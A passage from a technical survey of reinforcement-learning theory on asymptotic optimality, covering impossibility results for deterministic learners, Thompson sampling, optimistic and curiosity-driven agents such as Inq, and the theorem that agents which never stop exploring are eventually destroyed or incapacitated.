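Suppose, for example, that the learner is UCB1, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward. On a two-armed machine of this kind, both averages stay at 0, so UCB1 always pulls the arm it has pulled less often. But at every step, the other arm would have given a reward of 1.

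A more sophisticated program also fails, because an environment that defeats it can be built to contain it. Lattimore and Hutter credit this idea to earlier work by Shane Legg. The construction doesn't work against an incomputable policy, because the environment would also be incomputable and therefore outside the class.

The argument also fails as it stands for a learner that tosses coins, since a copy of the program can't predict the tosses. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computer with a source of random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they considered it unlikely. A small change to the environment shows that they were right, at least for learners whose action probabilities can be calculated from the history. The changed environment rewards the button that the learner is less likely to press. It can calculate the probabilities only approximately, so it may reward the wrong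 button when they are nearly equal. But if its error is at most 1/8, the learner presses the rewarded button with a probability of at most 5/8. The learner's value is then at most 5/8 and the informed agent's is 1, so the gap is at least 3/8 at every step.

### When the horizon grows in proportion to age

If we drop the requirement that a computer could run the learner, whether weak optimality is possible depends on the discount. Lattimore and Hutter prove that it is impossible for deterministic policies with the weights

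$$\gamma_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)},\qquad\text{for which}\qquad \Gamma_t=\frac1t .$$

At step $t$, a share $t/(t+k)$ of the weight on future steps lies beyond the next $k$ steps, so the next $t$ steps carry half the weight. At step 1,000, the agent gives the next 1,000 steps as much weight as all later ones together, and at step one million the same holds for the next million.

Let up pay 1/2 again in $\mu$, and let down pay 1/4. Consider a run of down that begins at step $t$ and lasts $t$ steps, so that it doubles the agent's age. At a step $s$ during the run, the steps still to come in it carry a share $1-s/(2t)$ of the remaining weight, and each of them loses 1/4. So

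$$G_s\;\ge\;\tfrac14\Big(1-\frac{s}{2t}\Big),$$

which is 1/8 at the start of the run and 1/16 halfway through. The first half of the run makes up a quarter of the agent's life up to step $2t$. The average gap at that step is therefore at least $\tfrac14\times\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac1{64}$, however large $t$ is. If the learner kept making such runs, its average gap would keep returning to at least 1/64. A weakly optimal learner must therefore stop making them after some step $T$.

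The second environment $\nu$ again agrees with $\mu$ until step $T$. After that, down continues to pay 1/4 until the agent has pressed it throughout a run that began at some step $t\ge T$ and lasted $t$ steps. From then on, down pays 1. The learner never makes such a run, so its value is at most 1/2. An informed agent that takes over at step $t$ earns 1/4 on the first half of the weight and 1 on the second half, for a value of

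$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac14+\tfrac12\times1=\tfrac58 .$$

The gap is at least $\tfrac58-\tfrac12=\tfrac18$ at every step from $T$ on, and so the average gap can't go to zero.

An environment can hide a reward behind a run of steps that takes up a fixed share of the horizon and is still worthwhile for the informed agent. The learner must keep testing for such rewards, because one may become available after its latest test. If the horizon is proportional to age, each test takes up a fixed share of the learner's life, so the average gap doesn't shrink to zero. With geometric discounting at $\gamma=0.99$, by contrast, a test of 29 steps takes up 2.9% of a life of 1,000 steps but only 0.003% of a life of a million.

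Legg and Hutter had suggested replacing discounting with a restriction to environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this doesn't help, because all their impossibility results still hold in that setting, while their positive result does not.

### The limits in Leike's thesis

Leike restates the limit on strong optimality and the limit for growing horizons, and emphasises that both hold only for deterministic policies. The proofs build $T$ into $\nu$, which relies on the learner making its last long run in $\mu$ at one particular step. A randomised learner may make that run at different steps in different histories, so a single $T$ may not work for all of them.

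Leike also states that a learner must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon, to be asymptotically optimal. A shorter exploration could miss a reward that an informed agent would consider worth waiting for.

Lattimore and Hutter expected their result for the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ to extend to other discounts whose horizons grow in proportion to age. According to Leike, Lattimore proved this in his 2013 doctoral thesis. A deterministic policy can be weakly optimal only if, for every tolerance, the effective horizon becomes negligible compared with the agent's age. No deterministic policy is therefore weakly optimal for any power discount $t^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$. The same thesis describes a learner called BayesExp, which is weakly optimal if the horizon never shrinks and becomes negligible in this sense.

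The table gives the number of future steps that carry 99% of the remaining weight for three discounts.

| Discount weights | At step 10,000 | At step 1,000,000 | Can a deterministic policy be weakly optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.99^t$ | 459 | 459 | Yes |
| $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | about 940 | about 9,200 | Yes |
| $1/(t(t+1))$ | 990,000 | 99,000,000 | No |

With the weights in the middle row, the agent looks further ahead over time, but its horizon shrinks as a share of its age, from 9% at step 10,000 to less than 1% at step one million.

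### Exploring in bursts

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a learner that is weakly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The learner has a list of these environments, $\mu_1,\mu_2,\mu_3,\dots$, and its model is the first one consistent with everything it has seen. Most of the time it takes the action that is optimal in this model, but at step $n$ it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/n$. A burst lasts about $\log n$ steps, during which the learner chooses its actions by tossing a fair coin.

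The learner changes its model only when a percept contradicts it, and then moves further down the list. No percept can contradict the true environment, so the learner never moves past it. After finitely many changes, the learner therefore keeps one model forever. This model may be false, but it correctly predicts everything the learner sees from then on.

A false model can be harmful in two ways. It can overestimate the reward from the actions that look best under it. The learner discovers this error by taking those actions, so the error can't persist once the model has stopped changing. The model can also underestimate some other plan, which the learner never tries because it looks inferior, and only exploration can correct that error.

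Suppose that such a plan would improve the learner's value by at least some fixed amount, and that opportunities to use it recur often enough to keep the average gap above zero. Under geometric discounting, following the plan must produce an observation that contradicts the model within a fixed number of steps $h$, because later rewards carry too little weight to explain the improvement. Each burst that starts at a suitable moment and lasts long enough has the same positive chance, roughly $2^{-h}$, of following the plan for those $h$ steps. Infinitely many bursts start at such moments, so with probability 1 one of them eventually follows the plan and contradicts the model. But the model has stopped changing, so no such plan can exist. Following the model is therefore optimal on average in the long run.

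The bursts must be frequent enough for this argument but rare enough not to spoil the average. With a probability of $1/n$ at step $n$, the expected number of bursts is about 14 in the first million steps and grows without limit. With $1/n^2$, the expected total would be less than 2 over an infinite life, so exploration would eventually stop for good. With a constant probability of 1%, the bursts would continue but take up a fixed share of the learner's life.

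The length matters because isolated random actions can't find a reward that takes several steps to unlock. If the learner randomised single steps with probability $1/n$, it would randomise two successive steps with probability about $1/n^2$, which would happen only finitely often. Bursts of ten steps would still miss a reward that takes eleven. Since $\log n$ grows without limit, the bursts eventually exceed any fixed $h$, yet the learner spends only about 100 of the first million steps exploring. With $\gamma=0.99$, fewer than 1% of those steps have a burst within the next 459, so on nearly all of them the learner's value is close to what it would get by following the model without interruption.

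The guarantee applies only to the history this learner produces. It could not hold after every possible history. If it did, a variant of Hutter's theorem would imply that the Bayes-optimal learner is also optimal on average, which Orseau proved false.

### How much the limits matter

Lattimore and Hutter accept that their results look bad for artificial general intelligence, since nobody can build an incomputable learner. Their own weakly optimal learner is incomputable even with access to random numbers, because no program can find the first computable environment consistent with a history. They offer several replies.

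A computer with access to true randomness might succeed where a deterministic one fails, but the environment that rewards the less likely button largely rules this out. Leike describes another way around the limit, a weakly optimal learner that is "limit computable". A program can produce a series of guesses at this learner's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but there is never a guarantee that the current guess is correct.

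Lattimore and Hutter also reply that the environment that rewards disagreement is about as complex as the learner it defeats, and that the world doesn't usually work against an agent. They make an exception for environments that are themselves learning agents, which could lead to an arms race of ever more complex programs. The problem disappears in smaller classes of environments. For example, a program can list all finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards, so a computer with random numbers can run the bursting learner for that class. The class is large, but it doesn't contain the environment that defeats the learner, because that environment has to take account of the whole history.

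This reply is reasonable for the result about computable learners, but it doesn't cover the other two. Those proofs use environments with two buttons and a rule about runs, in which only the number $T$ depends on the learner. A $T$ of about a million can be written in 20 bits, far fewer than a capable learner's program would need. A better objection to the result for growing horizons is that the required run gets longer as the agent gets older. Few real tasks behave like this, and a reward that always took the same number of steps to unlock would not force a learner to spend a fixed share of its time exploring.

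Lattimore and Hutter also suggest looking for a standard weaker than weak optimality, though they had already chosen the least demanding standard of its kind that they thought made sense. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) nevertheless keeps both of their definitions and applies them to the larger class of all computable stochastic environments.

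Their remaining reply is that in practice people care about what an agent does soon, which a theorem about the limit doesn't cover. The bursting learner can fall far short of the informed agent for a very long time. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, up pays 1/2, and down pays nothing until the tenth press in a row, after which it always pays 1. The informed agent's value is 0.91. If the learner's model recommends pressing up forever, the learner's value is about 0.5 until a burst happens to contain ten downs in a row. The chance of such a burst in the first billion steps is less than one in ten.

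## Thompson sampling and other learners that do converge

The bursting learner explores by tossing coins, regardless of what it believes. In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for slot machines in 1933, the learner draws an environment from its posterior and acts on it, so its exploration depends on its uncertainty. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected value gap of Thompson sampling goes to zero in every countable environment class, including the class of all computable environments, where the Bayes-optimal learner can fail.

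### Acting on a guess

The algorithm needs a list of tolerances $\varepsilon_1\ge\varepsilon_2\ge\dots$ that shrinks to zero. It then repeats two steps:

1. At step $t$, draw an environment $\rho$ from the posterior.
2. Follow the optimal policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon, $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.

The Bayes-optimal learner with $\gamma=0.5$ never left the safe arm that pays 0.6. A Thompson-sampling learner with the same prior has a 0.3 probability of drawing the good world, in which case it pulls the untried arm. If it draws the bad world, it pulls the safe arm, which leaves the posterior unchanged, so the probability of drawing the good world next time is still 0.3. After ten draws, the probability that it still hasn't tried the arm is less than 3%.

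Trying a policy can lose the learner more than one round's reward, because it follows the policy it has drawn until the next draw, even if the evidence contradicts the environment that policy was based on. With a tolerance of 0.01, the learner pulls a bad arm seven times before it draws again, and loses 4.2 units of reward.

Redrawing at every step would avoid this waste but would break up longer plans. Suppose a button gives no reward until the tenth press in a row, and the learner assigns 10% probability to the world in which the button works this way. If it redrew at every step, its chance of completing ten presses in a row would be one in ten billion. If it followed each draw for long enough, it would complete them the first time it drew that world.

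In Orseau's search example, the Bayes-optimal learner stops searching after its failed search at step 5. A Thompson-sampling learner with the same beliefs eventually searches again on about one draw in 33, and it finds the reward if $\nu_6$ is the true environment.

### Why the expected gap vanishes

The proof first uses the gambler's argument from Hutter's theorem to show that each posterior weight converges and that the weight of the true environment $\mu$ stays above some positive number. From some step on, a finite set of environments holds nearly all the weight, and each environment in the set has weight at least some $w_{\min}>0$.

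The surviving environments must also make similar predictions about the learner's percepts. The proof compares two environments by the total variation distance $D$, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If an environment kept predicting the learner's percepts differently from the mixture, its weight would keep changing. Since the weights have settled, an environment drawn from the posterior very probably gives future percepts almost the same probabilities as $\mu$ does, as long as the learner keeps using Thompson sampling.

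This agreement isn't enough for a Bayes-optimal learner. The two worlds of the untried arm agree perfectly about safe pulls, and the learner's mistake concerns a plan that it never follows. Under Thompson sampling, the learner has a chance of following the optimal policy of every surviving environment $\nu'$. It draws $\nu'$ with probability at least $w_{\min}$, and draws it again next time with at least the same probability. Two draws are needed because a horizon that starts midway through one period extends into the next. Any disagreement about the plan therefore shows up in the predictions for Thompson sampling, reduced by a factor of at most $w_{\min}^2$:

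$$D\big(\mu^{\pi^*_{\nu'}},\rho^{\pi^*_{\nu'}}\big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{w_{\min}^2}\,D\big(\mu^{\pi_T},\rho^{\pi_T}\big).$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the Thompson-sampling policy, and both distances cover one effective horizon. With $w_{\min}=0.1$, if the distance under Thompson sampling is 0.0001, the distance under the plan is at most 0.01.

Let $\kappa$ be this bound plus the small weight of rewards beyond the horizon. Then

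$$V^*_\mu=V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\;\le\;V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho+\kappa\;\le\;V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho+\kappa\;\le\;V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu+2\kappa .$$

The middle inequality holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy in $\rho$. The others hold because $\mu$ and $\rho$ make nearly the same predictions for both policies. The learner therefore loses at most $2\kappa$ by acting on $\rho$ instead of the truth. This bound holds with probability approaching 1, and the gap never exceeds 1, so the expected gap goes to zero.

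The theorem allows any discount function with a finite sum, even one whose horizon grows in proportion to the learner's age. Such a learner can still waste as many steps as it has already taken, but the probability that it is doing so at any given step goes to zero over time. The proof gives no rate of convergence because the weight $w_{\min}$ depends on the history and has no lower bound that we can calculate in advance.

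### Mistakes that never quite stop

An agent that converges in mean can still make infinitely many mistakes, as Thompson sampling does in an example from Leike et al. The agent gets a reward of 1/2 per step while it stays in a room. It can also step into a corridor, where it gets no reward, and then either return at once or try a door at the far end. Trying the door when it is locked takes one more unrewarded step than returning. The door is always locked in environment $\nu_\infty$, but in $\nu_k$ it opens after step $k$ and leads to a better reward.

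Let $\nu_\infty$ be the true environment. However often the learner has tried the door, the environments in which it opens later remain possible. Their total weight stays the same until the next attempt, so the learner eventually draws one of them and heads for the door again. Once in the corridor, it is committed to trying the door. An informed agent would turn back and get a value of $\gamma/2$, while the learner's value is at most $\gamma^2/2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, these are 0.45 and 0.405, so the learner falls short by at least 0.045. This happens infinitely often with probability 1, so Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

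The attempts become very rare. If $\nu_k$ has prior weight $2^{-(k+1)}$ and $\nu_\infty$ has weight 1/2, then after a failed attempt at step 20, each draw has less than a one-in-a-million chance of picking an environment with a working door.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike and his co-authors list this as an open question. Convergence in mean does not imply weak asymptotic optimality.

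### Recoverability and regret

A vanishing value gap says nothing about what the learner lost on the way, as the two doors showed. Leike and colleagues connect the gap to regret through a condition on the environment. Suppose one agent has followed the informed policy up to step $t$, and another has followed some arbitrary policy $\pi$. An informed agent now takes over from each. The environment is recoverable if its expected value in the two positions becomes the same in the long run, however bad $\pi$ was:

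$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\big(V^*_\mu(h)\big)-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big(V^*_\mu(h)\big)\Big|\;\to\;0\qquad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

For a slot machine the difference is always zero, because earlier pulls don't affect later payouts. For the two doors it stays at 1.

Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on the discount. The delivery robot loses about 6 units on average if it has to start on the wrong floor. With $\gamma=0.99$, this lowers its value by 0.055 at both step 100 and step one million, so its world isn't recoverable even though it contains no trap. With the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the horizon grows, and the same loss lowers the value by about 0.03 at step 10,000 and 0.003 at step one million. According to Leike and colleagues, every finite world with this kind of two-way access is recoverable if the horizon grows, even if the agent can't see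 which state it is in.

If the environment is recoverable and the learner is asymptotically optimal in mean, the learner eventually gets nearly the best value still attainable from its own history. Recoverability makes that value nearly equal to the best value attainable from any rival's history. So from some step $t_0$ on, no rival's expected value exceeds the learner's by more than a small $\varepsilon$.

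This compares discounted rewards, and regret doesn't discount. To convert one into the other, the theorem requires that the discount weights be positive, that they never increase, and that the effective horizon become negligible compared with the agent's age. Then

$$R_m\;\le\;t_0+\varepsilon\,m+H_m(\varepsilon)\,\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The learner may lose all reward before $t_0$ and about $\varepsilon$ per step afterwards. The last term accounts for rewards after step $m$, which values near step $m$ include but regret excludes. With $t_0=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the bound after a million steps is about 20,400 units, or 2% of the maximum. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the average regret goes to zero.

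Each requirement on the discount rules out a particular failure. If some steps had no weight, losses there would not affect the learner's objective, and weights that swing up and down would have a similar effect. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, the learner could keep exploring for a fixed share of its life. With the weights $t^{-2}$, the last term alone is about 100 times $m$. A discount that suits both recoverability and this theorem must therefore let the horizon grow, but more slowly than the agent's age.

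### When the informed agent has high regret

An informed agent's value gap is zero by definition, so the theorem also applies to it in a recoverable environment, and its regret grows more slowly than time. Without recoverability, knowing the true environment does not guarantee that regret grows this slowly.

Suppose an agent lives in a valley where it earns 1/2 per step. A 200-step walk without reward leads to another valley, where it would earn 1 per step, and the way back is equally long. At $\gamma=0.99$, leaving is worth $0.99^{200}\approx0.13$ and staying is worth 0.5, so the informed agent stays forever, although it knows the rewards in the other valley. A policy that left at the first step would earn $m-200$ in $m$ steps, so the informed agent's regret is $m/2-200$.

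With the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the informed agent stays at first but leaves around step 21,000, when 200 steps without reward are a small enough part of its weighted future. Its regret then stops growing at about 10,500 units.

A growing horizon can't undo an irreversible choice made early. Suppose that at step 1, and only then, the agent may exchange a steady reward of 1/2 per step for a reward of 1 per step over the next 100 steps and nothing afterwards. Under the same weights, those 100 steps have more than 99.9% of the total weight, so the informed agent accepts, and its regret eventually grows by 1/2 per step. Here the informed policy itself gives up future reward, which is why the definition of recoverability takes the absolute value of the difference.

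### The price of exploring

Thompson sampling can also be much worse than the Bayes-optimal learner for a long time. Leike and his co-authors describe a machine with one good arm and $n$ others, of which one is perfect and the rest pay nothing. Suppose the good arm pays 0.999, the perfect one pays 1, and there are 1,000 others, all equally likely to be the perfect one. At $\gamma=0.99$, the Bayes-optimal learner pulls the good arm forever. But in every possible world the best policy pulls the perfect arm, so a Thompson-sampling learner never pulls the good arm and tries the others one by one until it finds the perfect one.

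If Thompson sampling spends one round on each arm, it tries about 500 arms and loses about 500 units before it succeeds. It would lose far more if it followed each draw for an effective horizon. The Bayes-optimal learner loses 0.001 per round, so it takes 500,000 rounds to lose 500 units. After that, Thompson sampling stays ahead. An agent with $\gamma=0.99$ gives almost no weight to rewards that far away, so the search is not worthwhile under its own discounting.

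### Optimistic agents

An optimistic agent picks the environment with the highest achievable value among those the evidence has not ruled out, rather than drawing one at random. It follows the best policy for that environment until a percept contradicts it. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) extends this principle, which also underlies UCRL2, from Markov decision processes to arbitrary finite classes of environments.

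In a finite class of deterministic environments, each contradiction removes at least one candidate, so after finitely many changes the agent keeps one hypothesis $\nu^*$ forever. Like the bursting learner's final model, this hypothesis may be false, but no later percept contradicts it. The agent's true value therefore equals the value that $\nu^*$ promises, and no remaining candidate promises more. Since the true environment is among these candidates,

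$$V^{\pi}_\mu=V^*_{\nu^*}\;\ge\;V^*_\mu ,$$

so the agent acts optimally at every later step. It has no prior that could mislead it. Faced with the untried arm, it pulls that arm in the first round, and if the arm is bad it returns to the safe one with a total loss of 0.6.

Sunehag and Hutter also limit the number of bad steps. With geometric discounting and value on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent is more than $\varepsilon$ below optimal on at most

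$$|\mathcal{M}|\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of environments in the class. For ten environments, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 4,600 steps. Like a PAC bound, it doesn't say when those steps occur.

Random percepts may never rule out an environment completely, so the agent for this case drops an environment when the history's probability under it falls below $z$ times the history's probability under the best candidate. The probability that this removes the true environment is at most $z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$, or 0.9% with ten environments and $z=0.001$. If the true environment is never removed, the value gap goes to zero. Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to some infinite classes that finitely many environments can approximate closely, such as all Markov decision processes with a given number of states.

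These agents are deterministic and yet get arbitrarily close to optimal, which Lattimore and Hutter proved impossible for the class of all computable environments. Their proof needs a class in which, whenever the learner stops exploring, some environment has a reward that appears just afterwards. No finite class is large enough for this. In a larger class, an optimistic agent can do very badly. Suppose the room behind the corridor door gives a reward of 1 at every step, and let $\gamma=0.9$. After every failed attempt, the class still contains an environment in which the door has just opened, where going back has a value of 0.81, compared with 0.5 for staying. The optimistic agent therefore returns to the door immediately after each failure and never gets any reward.

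### The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner

Cohen and colleagues' agent, which they call Inq, usually follows the Bayes-optimal policy but sometimes takes an action because of what it expects to learn. It measures learning by how far the posterior moves. If a history $h$ continues with $h'$, the information gain is

$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid hh')\,\ln\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)} .$$

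For each length $m$, Inq works out the plan of $m$ steps with the highest expected information gain, called an expedition. It takes the next action of this expedition with probability

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\times\text{expected information gain}\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The first term keeps all the probabilities together from exceeding 1. Inq also considers continuing expeditions that would have begun one, two or more steps earlier, with the same probability at each stage as at the start.

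With a prior of 0.01 on the untried arm being good, the expected information gain from pulling it is 0.056. At $\eta=1$, Inq therefore pulls it with probability at least 5.6% in every round until it learns the arm's reward. The Bayes-optimal learner with $\gamma=0.99$ never pulls it. Inq would also explore an arm whose reward is either 0 or 0.1, even though the safe arm gives 0.6. Thompson sampling never pulls such an arm, because it isn't the best choice in any environment in the class.

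This curiosity eventually runs out because Inq has only a finite amount to learn. Its prior must have finite entropy, a measure of its initial uncertainty, and the information it expects to gain over an infinite life can't exceed that entropy. For the machine that pays out either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal prior weights, the proof implies that the probability of a one-step expedition exceeds 10% on an average of at most 139 steps.

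All the exploration probabilities therefore go to zero with probability 1. Since they depend on expected information gain, the expected information gain of even the most informative plan of any fixed length also goes to zero. Inq's predictions are then nearly correct for every plan of that length, including those it doesn't follow. If its horizon is bounded, as with geometric discounting, the plan that looks best under its beliefs is nearly optimal in the true environment. Inq rarely departs from that plan, so its value gap goes to zero with probability 1, which makes it strongly asymptotically optimal.

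Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no deterministic policy can achieve this relies on the learner being certain to finish a long run of "down" presses once it starts one, which makes its value low when it starts. Inq decides at random, at every step, whether to continue. Even halfway through a run, it will probably return to the best-looking action, so its value stays close to the informed agent's. Over an infinite life it can still complete infinitely many runs, so there is no last run after which a reward could be hidden. In the corridor, Thompson sampling is committed to trying the door, whereas Inq will most likely turn back.

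Completing long runs this way takes a very long time. Suppose a learner explores at step $t$ with a probability that is a fixed power of $t$. To keep completing runs of 29 exploratory steps forever, that probability can't fall faster than $t^{-1/29}$, which is still 62% at step one million. Inq adjusts its exploration to what remains to be learned, but Cohen and colleagues don't prove a rate for it either. Inq is also incomputable in the class of all computable environments, as every strongly optimal learner must be.

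They tentatively suspect that no learner with a growing horizon can be strongly optimal in this class, because the horizon could grow faster than the learner's knowledge of the distant future. The known guarantees therefore suit different discounts. Inq needs a bounded horizon, with which even an ordinary two-way world may not be recoverable. In the world with two valleys and $\gamma=0.99$, Inq comes to match an informed agent that stays in the poorer valley.

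Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Inq on square grids where one cell dispenses a reward 75% of the time. On a 10-by-10 grid it did about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp, and on a 20-by-20 grid it beat Thompson sampling. They think this is because all the agents planned only six steps ahead. A Thompson-sampling agent often samples a world in which the dispenser is further away than that, and then moves at random, while Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit new cells. If so, the difference might disappear with better planning.

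### When the actions converge too

In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2010), Ortega and Braun study a version of Thompson sampling that redraws at every step, which they call the Bayesian control rule. They prove that the learner's action probabilities converge to those of the informed policy on practically every run.

The class of environments must be finite, and two further conditions must hold. The first, boundedness, concerns the evidence for the true environment against a rival, measured by the sum of

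$$\ln\frac{\mu(e_t\mid h a_t)}{\nu(e_t\mid h a_t)}$$

over time. With high probability, this sum must always stay within a fixed distance of its expected value, whichever of the candidate policies the learner follows and on whichever steps it follows them.

Taken literally, the requirement that the evidence stay within a fixed distance of its expected value excludes ordinary slot machines. Suppose the left arm pays out 80% of the time and the right arm 20%, or the other way round. After 100 pulls, the evidence has an expected value of 83 and a standard deviation of 11. After 10,000 pulls, these are about 8,300 and 111, so the fluctuations eventually exceed any fixed distance. The learner still finds the better arm, because the expected value grows much faster than the fluctuations. The summary of *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* calls the paper's two conditions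 "necessary", but the theorem shows only that they are sufficient. *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) also describes them as sufficient.

The second condition, consistency, applies when a false environment looks the same as the true one while the learner follows the true environment's policy. It requires the policies for the two environments to choose the same actions in the long run. For an example where this fails, suppose two arms, left and right, always give a reward of 1/2, and a third gives 0.1 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The first environment's policy always pulls the left arm, and the second's always pulls the right arm. Neither policy pulls the third arm, so the learner can't find out which environment it is in. With equal prior weights, it switches at random between the left and right arms forever, so its actions never converge even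 though its value gap is always zero.

Ortega and Braun also ran simulations outside the scope of their theorem, on slot machines with ten arms and a continuous range of payouts. Over 1,000 rounds, the Bayesian control rule eventually performed as well as Gittins indices, which give the Bayes-optimal choice on such machines. It did worse in the early rounds, when the Gittins method explored more carefully. Calculating the indices took several hours, while the control rule needed no calculation in advance.

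### Universal agents from 2025 and 2026

Meulemans and colleagues (2025) study agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. They prove that a universal mixture's predictions converge along the histories that any given policy produces. This doesn't rule out an agent neglecting an arm. For convergence in value, they refer to Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies.

Kim and Lee's (2026) agent AIQI, which doesn't model the environment, comes closer to Inq's guarantee, but only up to a chosen tolerance. It avoids the limit on deterministic policies by acting at random with a small probability. Because this probability never falls, the proof doesn't show that the gap to the optimal agent shrinks to zero. Kim and Lee prove the result for geometric discounting and extend it to discounts that fall faster, so AIQI, like Inq, has a bounded horizon.

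With $\gamma=0.99$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem allows at most one random action in 10,000 steps. At these settings, AIQI must predict its total discounted reward over the next 917 steps. It can't check a prediction until those steps have passed, so it keeps 1,307 separate predictors and updates each with one new result every 1,307 steps.

Kim and Lee's theorem also gives no convergence rate. The proof has to cover plans of about 390 steps that AIQI would carry out only by taking a random action at every step. With two actions available, it therefore assumes that the predictions have become accurate to about one part in $10^{1680}$. AIQI may well perform acceptably long before that, but the theorem doesn't establish when.

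## Fatal mistakes and the mentor as a substitute benchmark

Learners such as Inq approach the informed agent because they never entirely stop trying things. This does no lasting harm at a slot machine, but in a dangerous world some of the things a learner can try are fatal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who also designed Inq, prove that a learner guaranteed to approach the informed agent in every computable environment is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, under one assumption about its true environment.

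### What "destroyed" and "incapacitated" mean

The theorem applies to events in general, of which the agent's destruction is only the most striking example. An event is any set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent opens a certain door at some point. Cohen and his co-authors deliberately leave open which histories count as the agent's destruction, and the theorem holds for any choice. One could choose those in which all rewards are 0 from some step on, or those in which the agent's actions stop affecting what it perceives. Each definition has awkward cases. For example, an agent that has started a copy of itself on another machine could be said to survive the loss of the original.

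An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. More exactly, there must be a computable plan, a fixed number of steps $k$ and a fixed probability $\varepsilon>0$ such that following the plan for $k$ steps at any of these opportunities causes the event with probability above $\varepsilon$. Otherwise the event "becomes inaccessible". An agent is incapacitated if its destruction has become inaccessible.

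This is a strange use of the word, and Cohen and his co-authors defend it with an example. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot can do so many things that some are bound to be dangerous. Mental hospitals, they note, even have to worry about pens. Taking away every dangerous option would also take away most of the others.

The definition also covers agents that nobody would call incapacitated. Suppose an agent keeps adding backup copies of itself in distant places, so that destroying them all takes longer every year. For any fixed $k$, $k$ steps will eventually be too few to destroy them all. The agent's destruction is then inaccessible, although the agent may be more capable than ever. The theorem therefore allows a third outcome, in which an agent meets the definition of "incapacitated" but remains capable.

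### Why the learner has to try everything

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1/2 per step for working and also has a red lever. Pulling the lever gives no reward and has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, which then receives 0 forever. The informed agent knows this and never pulls the lever.

Suppose a learner pulls the lever three times, survives, and never pulls it again. A second environment is identical until the fourth pull and pays 1 at every step from then on. The learner sees no difference between the two environments, so it also stops after three pulls in the second one and earns 1/2 per step. An informed agent that took over would pull the lever at once and earn 1 per step. The value gap stays at 1/2 forever, so the learner isn't asymptotically optimal.

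The same argument works for any other number of pulls, so an asymptotically optimal learner must pull the lever infinitely often, or until it is destroyed. Cohen and his co-authors call this the "Try Everything" lemma. It resembles Lattimore and Hutter's proof that a deterministic learner can't be strongly optimal, but it also covers randomised learners. Lattimore and Hutter's second environment changes at a fixed time step, which a randomised learner can evade. In the lemma's proof, the environment changes after a fixed number of attempts, and the proof shows for each number that the learner has probability 0 of stopping after exactly that many.

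A fatal plan may take several steps, such as ten moves that lead over a cliff. The proof covers these plans by induction on their length. If the learner makes the first nine moves infinitely often, it is infinitely often one move away from what might be a permanent reward of 1, and it must also make that move infinitely often.

The "No Heaven" assumption is that, in the true environment, the value of what the agent does never approaches 1. If the true environment already gave rewards near 1 at every step, the second environment would offer nothing better, and the learner could safely stop exploring. Rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often. For example, an agent whose rewards alternate between 1 and 0 has a value of about one half, which satisfies the assumption.

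The rest of the proof is short. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which goes to zero. For a weakly optimal learner the result is slightly weaker, because the opportunities must take up a positive share of the agent's time. Cohen and his co-authors add that the three agents they regard as asymptotically optimal (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq) try everything even where there is a heaven.

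The theorem does not limit how soon or how late any of this happens. Suppose a learner pulls the red lever at step $n$ with probability $1/(100n)$. It is certain to be destroyed eventually, but it has an 87% chance of surviving the first million steps, and its chance of survival falls to 10% only after about $10^{100}$ steps. The risk to an agent with a working life of a few years depends on how often it explores and how dangerous each attempt is, and the theorem limits neither.

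The theorem also requires a learner that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. A learner that could rule out the environment with the rewarding fourth pull would not need to make that pull. When Cohen presented the result online, a reader objected that he knew the laws of physics would not change tomorrow and didn't need to keep testing them. Cohen answered that the reader was only "pretty sure", and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty force the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. This is plausible, but it is not part of the theorem.

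### Optimal to the end

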